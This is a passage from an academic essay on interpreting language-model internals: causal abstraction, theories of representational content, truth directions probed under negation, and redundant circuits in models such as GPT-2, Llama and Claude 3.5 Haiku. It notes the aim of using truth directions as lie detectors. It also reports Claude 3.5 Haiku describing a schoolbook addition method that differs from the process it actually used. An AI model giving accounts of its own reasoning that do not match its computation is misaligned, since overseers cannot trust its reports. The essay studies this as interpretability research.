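Their criticism of a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction in that experiment on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so training might have found a direction that only produces one stored answer. The experiment with names does not have this fault, because its test sentences used different names and templates from its training sentences.

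Despite the disagreement, the exchange suggests several checks:

- Test a trained direction on examples that differ from those used to find it.
- Patch the whole component too. If one direction has a large effect and the component has none, two effects may normally cancel out, or the patch may have created a new route.
- Remove the disconnected part and repeat the patch. Given the objection from Wu and colleagues, a drop is a reason to investigate and does not settle the matter.
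- Find out which earlier components write to the direction and which later ones read from it. For their residual stream direction, Makelov and colleagues confirmed that the heads known to send the position signal write to it.
- Where possible, patch the residual stream. Everything that later layers receive from that token's earlier processing passes through it, so an earlier component cannot bypass the patch as it can with an MLP.

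### Causal abstraction

To say that a network *computes* whether the subject is plural is to claim more than that one patch works. It implies that the network derives this variable from the input and then uses it to choose the verb, as an algorithm with those steps would. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose a standard for such claims. An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if some map τ translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables so that interventions on the two agree:

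τ(network after an intervention) = algorithm after the matching intervention.

One of their examples is an algorithm that takes four bits. The variable B₁ is 1 if the first two bits are equal, B₂ is 1 if the last two are equal, and the output is 1 if B₁ and B₂ have the same value. A small network gives the same answers. Two of its neurons compute

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Both neurons are 0 if the first two bits are equal, and otherwise exactly one of them is 1. The proposed map therefore sets B₁ to 1 when the two neurons have the same value.

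To test this map, we run the network on 1100. The bits in each pair are equal, so the answer is 1. We then replace the two neurons' values with those they take on the input 1000, where the first two bits differ. In the algorithm, this changes B₁ to 0 and leaves B₂ at 1, so the network's answer should change to 0, and it does. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of this network because the network's answer matches the algorithm's for every such swap.

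In larger networks the match is rarely perfect. Researchers measure it by *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. They usually test a random sample because there are too many possible swaps to test them all. Wu and colleagues report about 70% for the position signal in GPT-2's residual stream, and about 85% for a reasoning task in the larger model Alpaca. Even a score of 100% would only show that the algorithm describes the network faithfully under the interventions tested.

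This standard gives "the network computes this variable" a definite meaning, and some philosophers go further and use a state's causal role to determine what it represents. But the standard depends on which maps are allowed. Geiger and colleagues describe a second system for the four bits, which computes B₁ and the final answer but has no separate variable for B₂. A researcher can still recover B₂ by checking whether B₁ equals the answer. Holding B₂ fixed at 1 then requires making the answer variable copy B₁, which is an unusual intervention. If it counts as legitimate, the second system also implements the original algorithm.

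*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that causal abstraction becomes vacuous if researchers place no restrictions on the map. If a layer's activations still identify the whole input, a flexible enough map could recover the input, calculate the variable itself, and find activations that lead to the required output. Researchers would then attribute to the network a calculation that the map performs. The paper reports over 80% interchange intervention accuracy with non-linear maps in networks with random weights, which had not learned any algorithm.

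Most studies avoid this by allowing only linear maps, as DAS does. But they may then miss variables that the network encodes in other ways, which is why the paper calls the situation a dilemma. Linear maps also offer limited protection, since Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction in an MLP with random weights.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) mentions two further problems. Interchange intervention accuracy assumes that different variables occupy separate activations, which may not be true of real networks. Researchers also have to propose the algorithms to test, and there are vastly more possible algorithms than they have tried. A high score therefore supports an algorithm only if the same kind of map scores much lower on a random network, and it favours that algorithm over its rivals only if they score lower too.

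### Predicting activity and predicting effects

A label can predict well when a unit is active but predict poorly what happens when someone changes the unit. Jing Huang and colleagues found this in 2023 for labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Wu and colleagues reported that some neurons correlated strongly with a concept but had little or no causal effect in tasks that used the concept.

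Correlation can mislead in this way even in a network with two neurons. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) describes a case where both neurons always have the same value and the output equals the second. The first neuron then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone does nothing. Ordinary texts can't reveal this, however many we use, because the neurons never differ on them. More generally, we can only learn from texts how the output responds to the kinds of variation they contain, and an intervention often moves the activations in other directions.

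Guo and colleagues measured how much this matters in four language models, using SAE latents that researchers might select because their activity correlates with correct answers. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Ablating the top-ranked latent hardly changed this probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that edit was only a quarter as large. The researchers chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

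In the main comparison, they predicted whether ablating a latent would raise or lower the probability of the right answer. One prediction came from a linear probe fitted to the latent's direction. The other used the gradient of the output, which shows how the output responds to a very small change in each activation. If Δ is the change that the ablation makes to the activations on a given prompt and ∇F is the gradient on that prompt, the predicted effect there is

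Δ · ∇F.

The gradient predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%, depending on the model. The probe scored worse than guessing partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. It read only the last token, where many latents were never active, so it predicted no change for those latents. Probes that averaged over all tokens mostly avoided this problem but still overstated the effects.

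Gradients take little compute, so they are useful for choosing which latents to test, but they are reliable only for moderate changes. When Guo and colleagues steered a latent at its highest observed strength, the gradient almost always predicted the direction of the effect correctly. At five times that strength, the actual effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size. Researchers therefore still have to run large interventions to learn their effects.

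This study tested numerical scores for selecting latents, not written labels. But a label that a model writes from activating excerpts rests on the same kind of evidence, so it has the same limitation. Consistent with this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that labels based on a unit's output predict the results of steering better than labels based on its input.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

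The same experiment can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. If steering with a feature reliably makes a chatbot more polite, that is good evidence that the feature is useful for control, but much weaker evidence that the chatbot normally uses it to decide how polite to be. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence separately for four kinds of claim:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
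|---|---|---|---|
| The label describes the feature | Selected excerpts that fit the label | The label predicts activity on new texts, both active and inactive | The label also survives difficult counterexamples and distinguishes the feature from similar ones |
| The feature predicts or diagnoses something | A correlation in the training data | Accurate predictions on new data, compared with a suitable baseline | The predictions hold in new settings, their probabilities are accurate, the baseline had the same labelled data, and researchers have checked for confounders and leaked answers |
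| The feature has a role in the mechanism | The feature is active alongside others, or the output changes in an experiment without proper controls | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | Researchers also vary the meaning of the input, control for reconstruction error, and test for other pathways or for the proposed links in the circuit |
| The feature can control behaviour | A few chosen successes | Better results than a baseline, with effects on other abilities measured | Baselines that select and apply features in comparable ways, with tests of robustness, side effects and how long the change lasts |

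## Choosing between rival contents that fit the same evidence

A unit can pass all of these tests and still fit several labels. Suppose that a unit is active in most sentences about dogs, and that ablating it makes a model less likely to go on about leashes and barking. The unit could stand for the word "dog", for dogs, for text about dogs, or for the prediction that "dog" comes next. New texts can separate some of these labels, because they disagree about when the unit should be active:

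| Text | The word "dog" | Dogs | Text about dogs | "dog" is likely next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She put mustard on the hot dog." | yes | no | no | no |
| "The puppy chewed my slipper." | no | yes | yes | no |
| "For lunch he bought a hot" | no | no | no | yes |

The columns for dogs and for text about dogs agree in every row. Adding more rows would not change this, because a text-only model receives information about dogs only through text.

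Mistakes cause a different problem. Suppose the unit is also active on a few texts about wolves. Either the unit stands for dogs and its activity on those texts is an error, or it stands for "dog or wolf" and there is no error.

### The disjunction problem

The philosopher Jerry Fodor described this difficulty for minds in 1987. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain it with a brain state that dogs normally cause but that a horse in poor light sometimes causes too. If whatever causes the state is part of its content, the state means "dog, or horse in poor light", and it is correct when the horse causes it. The same reasoning applies to every apparent mistake, so the state can never be wrong. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, after the "or" in such contents. A second difficulty arises even when a dog causes the state. The dog does so through reflected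 light and an image on the retina, and either of those could be the content instead.

A unit can look polysemantic because the network makes mistakes. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue, describes a hypothetical unit for horses that also activates on a cow at night. Someone who collects its activating examples will find horses and cows, and may conclude that the unit mixes two concepts.

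The examples can also mislead when the network makes no mistakes. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, discusses a unit labelled "airplane" in an image model that had learned to recognise hangars and airfields. The network may only be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars where we see a plane. Artificial images could help distinguish these possibilities, since they can show such a tube that is not a plane.

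### Information and function

The simplest theory of content is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. Fred Dretske is its best-known defender. The theory doesn't require an interpreter, since whether two things correlate doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of them. It also explains why linear probes seem relevant to content. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) cites probes that read the state of a game board from a language model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%.

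But information favours the disjunction. Take 1,000 texts, of which 100 are about dogs and 10 about wolves, and suppose the unit is active on exactly those 110. The *mutual information* between a property Z and the activations h is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) measures our uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) what remains once we know the activations. For "dog", this comes to 0.42 bits. For "dog or wolf", it is 0.50 bits, because the unit's activity then leaves no uncertainty. A rule that picks the most informative label would always pick one that leaves no mistakes. Dretske's own notion of information is stricter still: a state carries the information that a dog is present only if one is. If content were simply information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible.

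*Teleosemantics* adds a standard of correctness based on function. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but they exist because ancestral hearts pumped blood, so pumping is their function and a heart that stops is failing at it. Ruth Millikan applied this idea to representation. A state represents dogs if its function is to respond to dogs, and it can fail to do so. Training could give functions to parts of a network. If gradient descent strengthened our unit because its activity on dog texts improved the model's predictions, then its activity on wolves is a by-product and counts as an error.

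Nicholas Shea's version starts from a system's *task functions*, the behaviours that the whole system produces reliably and that selection or learning has stabilised. An internal state represents the condition whose correlation with that state helps explain how the system succeeds at its task. This suits artificial networks, which have a training objective but no evolutionary history.

The main difficulty is that several contents often explain the same success. A toad that snaps at small black dots eats well because the dots are usually flies, and it isn't obvious from the toad's history whether it represents flies or small black dots. A language model's first and longest training stage rewards it only for predicting the next token. On a strict reading, every unit from this stage would have a function that concerns text, even one that is active exactly when the text mentions a dog. Later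 stages reward helpful or correct answers, which do depend on what dogs are like. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that these stages have different objectives, and that it is unclear whether learning from examples in the prompt should also count as stabilising a function. Another question is whether a system can have contents if it has the right organisation but no history, like Swampman, the philosopher Donald Davidson's imaginary duplicate of a person, created by a chance lightning strike.

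### Causal role

Another option is to look at what the rest of the network does with the unit. Geiger and colleagues apply this to their algorithm that checks whether two pairs match. If the last two inputs stand for facial expressions, the variable B₂ represents that the two expressions are the same, because that is its role in the algorithm. Any part of a network that implements B₂ would have the same content. The approach fits interpretability well, since interventions measure causal roles directly.

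A comment on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp* suggests how causal roles might deal with mistakes. Suppose someone is looking at a cow in the dark. If they expect to see a horse when a light comes on, they have mistaken the cow for a horse. If they expect brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability, they are thinking "horse or cow" and have made no mistake. We could likewise check what our model predicts after a wolf activates the unit. If it predicts a leash and an owner, it is treating the wolf as a dog. If it splits its probability between a leash and a pack, "dog or wolf" is the better label.

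The disjunction problem returns when we ask which algorithm the network implements. Suppose a network follows the matching algorithm except on one pair of inputs, which it wrongly treats as the same. We could say that it misrepresents that pair. But a second algorithm with this exception built in would describe the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the network made no mistake. Geiger and colleagues give two reasons why the first might still be the better explanation. The larger system may treat the exception as an error and tend to correct it, and simpler algorithms may predict behaviour better on new inputs. These are reasonable grounds for choosing, but as Geiger and colleagues accept, they depend on what we want the explanation for.

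The argument about B₂ also assumed that the inputs already stood for faces, which causal roles inside the network can't establish. Roles inside a text-only model can show that a unit links "puppy" to "bark", but not whether that link is about animals or only about words. Defenders of causal-role theories can extend the roles beyond the model, to the people who write its training text and use its answers, or they can add a separate theory of reference.

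### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan thinks it is a mistake to search for one true content, a view that Heemskerk (2025) describes and opposes in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*. Egan says a full explanation of a cognitive ability consists of the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the algorithm and structures that compute it, and the conditions in the world that normally accompany its internal states. She considers calling one of those conditions the content a *gloss* that helps readers connect the theory to what they care about. For example, a neuroscientist who studies face recognition will say that a cell represents faces, although its activity correlates equally well with face-like shapes, or with two dots above a curved line.

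This view is attractive for neural networks, where researchers can read every weight. We could explain the model's output by listing which texts activate our unit and which logits it raises, without deciding whether the unit *really* means "dogs" or "text about dogs". But what counts as a mistake would then depend on the gloss we chose, so we could no longer explain a wrong answer by saying that the network misrepresented something, except as a convenient summary.

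Heemskerk replies with a 2017 study of face cells in macaques by Le Chang and Doris Tsao. They described each face with 25 numbers for its shape, such as the height of the eyes, and 25 for its appearance, such as skin texture. Every cell computed the dot product of those 50 numbers with its own list of 50. Some cells responded mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. Heemskerk argues that because the mathematics is the same for both types, Chang and Tsao must have told them apart by content.

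I don't think this refutes Egan.

The cells' lists of 50 numbers differ, so the cells compute different functions when described in more detail. Heemskerk answers that the features of faces to which each cell responds determine those numbers, and nothing in mathematics does. But Egan's explanation already includes such links between internal states and the world. The example shows that the explanation needs those links, but it is less clear that it needs one of them to be *the* content.

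Heemskerk's other point, which is more useful in practice, is that content should be limited to what later stages of the brain can decode. Researchers can often decode more from a brain than the brain itself does, but changing information that later stages can't decode would make no difference to the system. The same limit should apply to what a probe reads from a network.

### Harding's conditions as tests

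Harding takes three conditions that many of these theories share and turns them into experiments on language models, without choosing between the theories. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries *information* about the property, the system *uses* that information for a task, and the pattern could *misrepresent* the property.

A probe tests the first condition. Its expected cross-entropy is never lower than H(Z | h), so the activations carry at least H(Z) minus that cross-entropy in information about Z. For example, if half of the sentences have plural subjects, H(Z) is 1 bit. If the probe's expected cross-entropy is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about grammatical number.

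For the second condition, researchers remove the information and see whether performance drops. They don't know how later layers read the activations, so Harding requires the intervention a to make every plausible probe g less certain:

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)).

She suggests that plausible probes are linear and no larger than necessary. In one of her examples, BERT assigns "waves" a higher probability than "wave" in the gap in "The man with the children [MASK] at us". If BERT uses the grammatical number of the nouns, removing that information should make the two verbs about equally likely. The intervention also has to leave all other information intact, because if it damaged the information that "man" is the subject, the verb might change for that reason.

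Harding's account of error suggests a test for the third condition. A representation is incorrect if it leads later layers to process an input as though the input had a property it lacks. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a probe shows that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers could change the activations so that the probe detects a noun instead. If BERT then classifies the sentence as grammatical, the misrepresentation explains the mistake.

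The same test can be run on wolf texts. Switching the unit off there should improve the model's predictions if the unit stands for dogs, and worsen them if it stands for "dog or wolf". This gives the disjunction problem an experimental answer, but only relative to a task, here predicting text.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to that restriction because under it a unit might represent dogs in one task but not in another, which makes claims about content less general. It also rejects the third condition, arguing that the possibility of error explains nothing by itself. That may be right about explanation, but without some standard of error we could not tell whether a unit represents "dog" or "dog or wolf".

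### Directions for truth

These issues matter most for directions that seem to separate true statements from false ones. Researchers want to use these directions to detect lies, by comparing what a model says with what it internally treats as true. But most true statements that people write down are also widely believed and often asserted, so a direction could track truth, common belief or frequent assertion.

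In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a model's activations for true and false statements, and presented this as a way to extract the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that the classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements, and argued that a state is a belief only if the system uses it. Marks and Tegmark responded with new datasets and interventions. They found directions that separated true from false statements across topics and sentence structures and that affected the model's output, though they examined only particular layers.

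In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the negation test at every layer of four models. Their main results concern Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They trained a linear probe at each layer on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then applied it to negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, the probes began to classify negated statements correctly too.

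Such a consistent reversal suggests what the early direction does track:

| Statement | True | City and country belong together |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Australia | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes |
| Paris is not in Australia | yes | no |

A direction for "the city and country belong together" would classify the first two statements correctly and the last two incorrectly. Poulis and colleagues say the early probes mainly capture whether a sentence is negated. But a direction that recorded only the word "not" could not separate the first two statements, so the label in the last column fits better.

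They also measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along a direction that reverses under negation and how much along one that does not. The shares were about 0.38 and 0.1 at layer 7, and about 0.33 each at layer 12. By the middle layers, the direction that does not reverse dominated. A 2024 study by Bürger and colleagues had concluded from layer 12 alone that models represent truth in a two-dimensional subspace. That subspace now looks like an intermediate stage before truth is represented along a single direction.

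Success on negation in the later layers counts against one simple rival to the label "true", that the direction tracks how often people have written the sentence, since hardly anyone writes that Paris is not in Australia. But it doesn't establish the label "true", because a better version of that rival also fits. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that models encode as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. Text that places Paris in France also implies that it is not in Australia, so this label predicts the same results as "true".

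Arithmetic is a harder test, because the training text is unlikely to contain many statements like "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48". Poulis and colleagues found that probes for arithmetic became accurate only in much later layers than probes for simple facts. Truth probes also generalised much less well when a statement took several steps to check. This counts against a single direction for truth in general, but the labels recorded whether the sums were correct, not whether the model represented them as correct. If the model had not worked out an answer, a probe could fail even if the model had a general truth direction. A fairer test would use only sums that the model gets right.

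Other results complicate the label further:

- Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 models with statements that were true, false or neither. They found that models do not encode truth and falsehood symmetrically and have a third signal for "neither". A low reading on a truth direction therefore need not mean "false".
- Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found consistent truth directions in only some models. The more capable ones had stronger directions, especially under negation.
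- Schouten and colleagues, whose 2025 work Poulis and colleagues cite, showed that a premise placed before a statement can change the probe's verdict on it. Some directions may therefore track what is true *given the preceding text*.

None of these experiments separates "true" from "widely believed", because statements about the locations of cities are usually both. A test would need statements on which the three labels disagree:

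| Statement | True | Widely believed | Often asserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bats are blind | no | yes | yes |
| A spoon is smaller than a cathedral | yes | yes | no |
| Santa Claus lives at the North Pole | no | no (among adults) | yes |
| A correct but obscure sum | yes | no | no |

Researchers would also have to check that the model gives the correct answers when asked directly. Suppose the direction classifies "bats are blind" as true. If the model answers that bats are not blind, the direction does not track what the model treats as true. But if the model also answers that bats are blind, the direction may still track what the model treats as true, even though the model is wrong.

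### Which disputes experiments can settle

Experiments can settle a dispute when the rival labels predict different activity or different effects. The negation test settled one for the early layers of Llama, and a test on common misconceptions could distinguish "true" from "widely believed". If an intervention that strengthens a direction changes the answer to "Is it true that bats are blind?" but not to "Do most people think that bats are blind?", the model uses the direction for truth and not for popular opinion.

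Other disputes remain even when all the results are known. Suppose a direction is active on true statements and on a few popular misconceptions, and the model repeats those misconceptions when asked. The labels "true, with some errors" and "true or a popular misconception" then fit the evidence equally well. An informational theory favours the second label. A causal-role theory favours the first if the model treats the misconceptions the same way it treats truths, for instance by drawing conclusions from them. On Egan's view, researchers may use whichever label suits their purpose.

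According to teleosemantics, the direction's content depends on which stage of training gave it its function. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after the later training that turns them into chatbots. Probes trained on the earlier model transferred to the later one, which suggests that the direction for truth already existed when the model had only learned to predict text. Its original function may then have been to track what writers tend to assert. But if later training kept the direction because it helped the model give correct answers, its function may now be to track truth. Researchers could test whether later training kept it for that reason, but no experiment can show which function fixes the content.

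Belief raises a similar choice. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. They treat belief as a matter of degree, so a direction that handles negation but fails on arithmetic can be belief-like to some extent. Someone building a lie detector from that direction needs to know where it fails more than how belief-like it is, because the detector will fail there too.

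## How one concept can be carried by several features and pathways

A network often contains several units that fit one label, such as the 101 latents labeled "plural nouns". If one is removed, the network may lose an ability completely, lose a little accuracy, or perform as before, depending on how the units work together.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) distinguishes two ways a computation can be plural, or "polyphonic" in the paper's term. It is *compositionally* plural if several parts have to contribute and none is sufficient alone, like a safe that opens only with two keys. It is *realisationally* plural if more than one circuit can do the task, so that another can take over when researchers suppress one, just as a house with two doors can be entered through either. A network can combine the two by having several circuits, each made of parts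 that work only together.

Two parts that work only together make up one causal ground, while two circuits that can each produce the result alone are candidates for two. The count can vary with the input. If a network can recognise plurals by a final "s" or by the word "many", it has two sufficient mechanisms for "many dogs" but only one for "dogs" or "many sheep".

### The same signal in several layers

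A direction that layer 5 writes to the residual stream remains after layer 6 unless some component cancels it. Someone who trains a separate SAE on each layer may therefore find a latent for the same signal in each SAE and give all these latents the same label. Lerner, Balcells and colleagues, in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared latents in adjacent layers and found that many had passed through from the previous layer. Others were roughly logical combinations of earlier latents, and some became more specialised in later layers.

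Signals can also repeat across tokens. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku and often found the same feature active on many neighbouring tokens, usually with similar connections at each one. They suggest that some features consistently represent the context across tokens.

Repetition of this kind is weak evidence for either sort of plurality, because researchers may have measured one signal several times. To check, they could remove the signal at layer 5. If the latent in layer 6 then stops activating, it was only passing the signal on. If it stays active, a later component must have computed the signal again.

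### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first works out that the state is Texas or goes directly from Dallas to Austin.

The researchers built an *attribution graph* using a method from the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*. The method replaces the model's MLPs with a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose features each read from one layer and can write to all later ones. The graph shows how strongly the features active on one prompt contribute to each other and to the output. The researchers removed the weaker connections, then manually grouped features with related meanings and similar roles.

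One such group, named "Texas", includes a feature that responds to text about law and government in Texas, though the legal part of its meaning has little to do with this question. As with SAEs, the concept may be split across features because of the size of the dictionary, so the split does not show that the model itself stores Texas in separate pieces.

The graph contains several routes to the answer:

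- "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. These combine with features labelled "say a capital" to activate "say Austin" features, which promote the answer.
- "Texas" and "say a capital" features also promote the answer directly.
- "Dallas" features have direct connections to "Austin" features, without going through Texas.

To test the graph, the researchers changed whole groups of features in the original model. When they inhibited the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" features weakened but "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they inhibited the "Texas" group and activated the "California" features that they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

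This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate representation of the state. It does not show whether every Texas feature is necessary or one would be enough, because the researchers changed them as a group.

After the swap, the prompt still mentioned Dallas, so the direct route should still have favoured Austin, but it did not determine the answer. The direct route might still be able to produce "Austin" by itself, since the swap actively promoted a rival answer. A better test would remove the Texas signal without adding another state. The example does not establish realisational plurality until someone shows that each route works alone.

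The direct route also calls for some caution because the graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original. Lindsey and colleagues note that cross-layer transcoders make connections that skip layers much more prominent. They also say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku combines information from two pathways to add 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 57 feed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other pathway finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

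The answer depends on both results. A sum near 92 could be 91 or 94, and a sum that ends in 5 could be 15 or 85. Together, the two results point to 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. If the estimate had been 89, the same reasoning would have given 85.

This example clearly shows compositional plurality, but only that kind of plurality. Lindsey and colleagues speak of "separate circuits" for the last digit and the size, while Queloz and Beckmann insist that these are pathways within one computation. Both descriptions can be right if they concern different tasks. The digit pathway alone can compute that the sum ends in 5, but it cannot compute the whole sum. The two pathways together therefore count as one ground for the ability to add.

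When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The graph for the answer 95 showed the same two pathways as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a different process. A model may therefore use different mechanisms to describe a procedure and to carry it out.

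### Many narrow heuristics

Many more parts can contribute. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four language models, mainly Llama3-8B. They patched each MLP and attention head with activations from another arithmetic problem to find which ones mattered, then did the same for individual neurons. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce correct answers.

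Nikankin and colleagues then plotted each important neuron's activity for every pair of numbers. Many neurons followed simple rules. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and others may respond because 226 is even. Some neurons directly raise the logits of answers that fit their rule, so each adds slightly to the logit of 158. Others pass on information about one of the two numbers for later layers to use. The researchers call the whole collection a "bag of heuristics".

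The researchers assigned a neuron to a rule if the prompts that activated it most overlapped sufficiently with the prompts the rule covers. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons matched a rule in this way. The researchers wrote the list of rules themselves after looking at the plots, and they acknowledge that the model may not use the same categories.

Two ablation experiments tested whether these rules mattered:

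- Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts it covers by 29 points on average, from 95%. Prompts outside the rule suffered less.
- Removing neurons from several rules that apply to the same prompt did far more damage than removing equally many neurons from rules that do not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

The model often still answers correctly after losing one heuristic, partly because the others still raise the logit of the right answer. This robustness need not be realisational plurality, as a simple model shows. Suppose that ten heuristics each add 1 to the logit of the correct answer, and that the answer wins if it gets at least 7. No single heuristic is sufficient or necessary. There are 120 sufficient combinations of seven, but any two of them share at least four heuristics, so it would be odd to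 say that the network has 120 mechanisms for subtraction. The experiments by Nikankin and colleagues show that many parts contribute and that the network tolerates some losses, but not that it has separate circuits.

The idea that heuristics add up also fits the model's mistakes. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the prompts it got wrong than to those it got right, but their total contribution to the correct answer was slightly smaller. The strength of the contributions therefore seems to matter more than their number.

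### Backup heads

The strongest evidence that more than one circuit can be sufficient on its own for the same task comes from searches in GPT-2, which found several with little overlap. In a more limited kind of redundancy, a component contributes more after researchers damage another one.

Queloz and Beckmann give an example from how GPT-2 handles the sentences about Mary and John. If researchers suppress one of the attention heads that copy the right name, backup heads in later layers compensate. Tom McGrath and colleagues named this kind of compensation the *hydra effect* in 2023, after the monster that grew new heads when somebody cut one off.

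A backup head can compensate for a missing one because later heads read the residual stream after earlier heads have written to it, so removing one head's contribution changes what later heads receive. Ablation can therefore understate a head's contribution. Suppose a head normally adds 3 to the logit of "Mary", and a backup head adds 2 only when the first head is missing. Ablating the first head lowers the logit by 1, a third of what that head normally contributes.

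Queloz and Beckmann treat backup heads as pathways within one circuit. This makes sense if the backups use the same earlier information about which name is repeated. The network then has two ways to copy the name but only one way to determine which name to copy, so the copying step is realisationally plural, though the whole task may not be. A backup that contributes nothing in the undamaged network is also not one of the mechanisms at work there, so it is unclear whether it should count as a separate causal ground.

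### Competing circuits

Mechanisms can also favour different answers. Queloz and Beckmann cite work from 2025 by Kim, Valentino and Freitas, and a later study led by Valentino, on how language models judge *syllogisms*, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. These studies identified a circuit that correctly evaluates an argument's logical form. Other mechanisms respond to the argument's content and can outweigh that circuit when the premises are implausible.

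For example, the model is less likely to accept the argument "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions" than a similar argument concluding that all apples are fruits. Both are valid (assuming that apples exist), so validity can't explain the difference.

The content mechanisms respond to plausibility, which often goes together with validity in ordinary arguments. They are not a necessary part of the formal judgment and couldn't replace it, so this is neither compositional nor realisational plurality in the ability to judge validity. We might say that the model has two grounds for calling an argument valid, but that doesn't mean both are grounds for the *concept* of validity.

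A wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks a correct mechanism. Queloz and Beckmann cite a 2025 study by Rai and colleagues in which models made mistakes balancing parentheses because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Amplifying the reliable ones could raise accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

Sometimes a single group of features supports both a wrong answer and the right one. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9". But together with features that indicate a further step, they also help the model use 9 as an intermediate result.

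### One adder for numbers, months, weekdays and hours

One mechanism can also serve several concepts. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and similar ones about weekdays and hours. They found that the model answers the August question by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving six steps around its circular representation of the months.

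They first used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines the two inputs. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap either the starting month or the number of months from one prompt into another with over 95% success. Just after the MLP, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, which suggests that the MLP had begun to combine the two inputs. Weekdays, hours and ordinary addition gave similar results.

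They then patched results from one task into another. Patching from "6+8=" into a question about months should make the model say "February", and this worked about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly. The success rate was at least 40% for all three kinds of calendar and clock question. Patching the other way, from "six months after August" into an addition problem, should give 14. The model never named a month, and it gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114.

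The patches also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September, so at this stage the model was representing the sum rather than the month. In prompts that the model answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", patching still revealed the correct sum 63% of the time. Many of these errors must have arisen later, when the model converted the sum to a month. Feucht and colleagues did not study how that conversion works.

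To find the neurons responsible, they measured how far each neuron in the layer 18 MLP writes to the subspace that carries the sum. If d is the neuron's output vector and the columns of R are perpendicular directions of length one that span this subspace, the measure is

ω = ‖Rᵀd‖ / ‖d‖,

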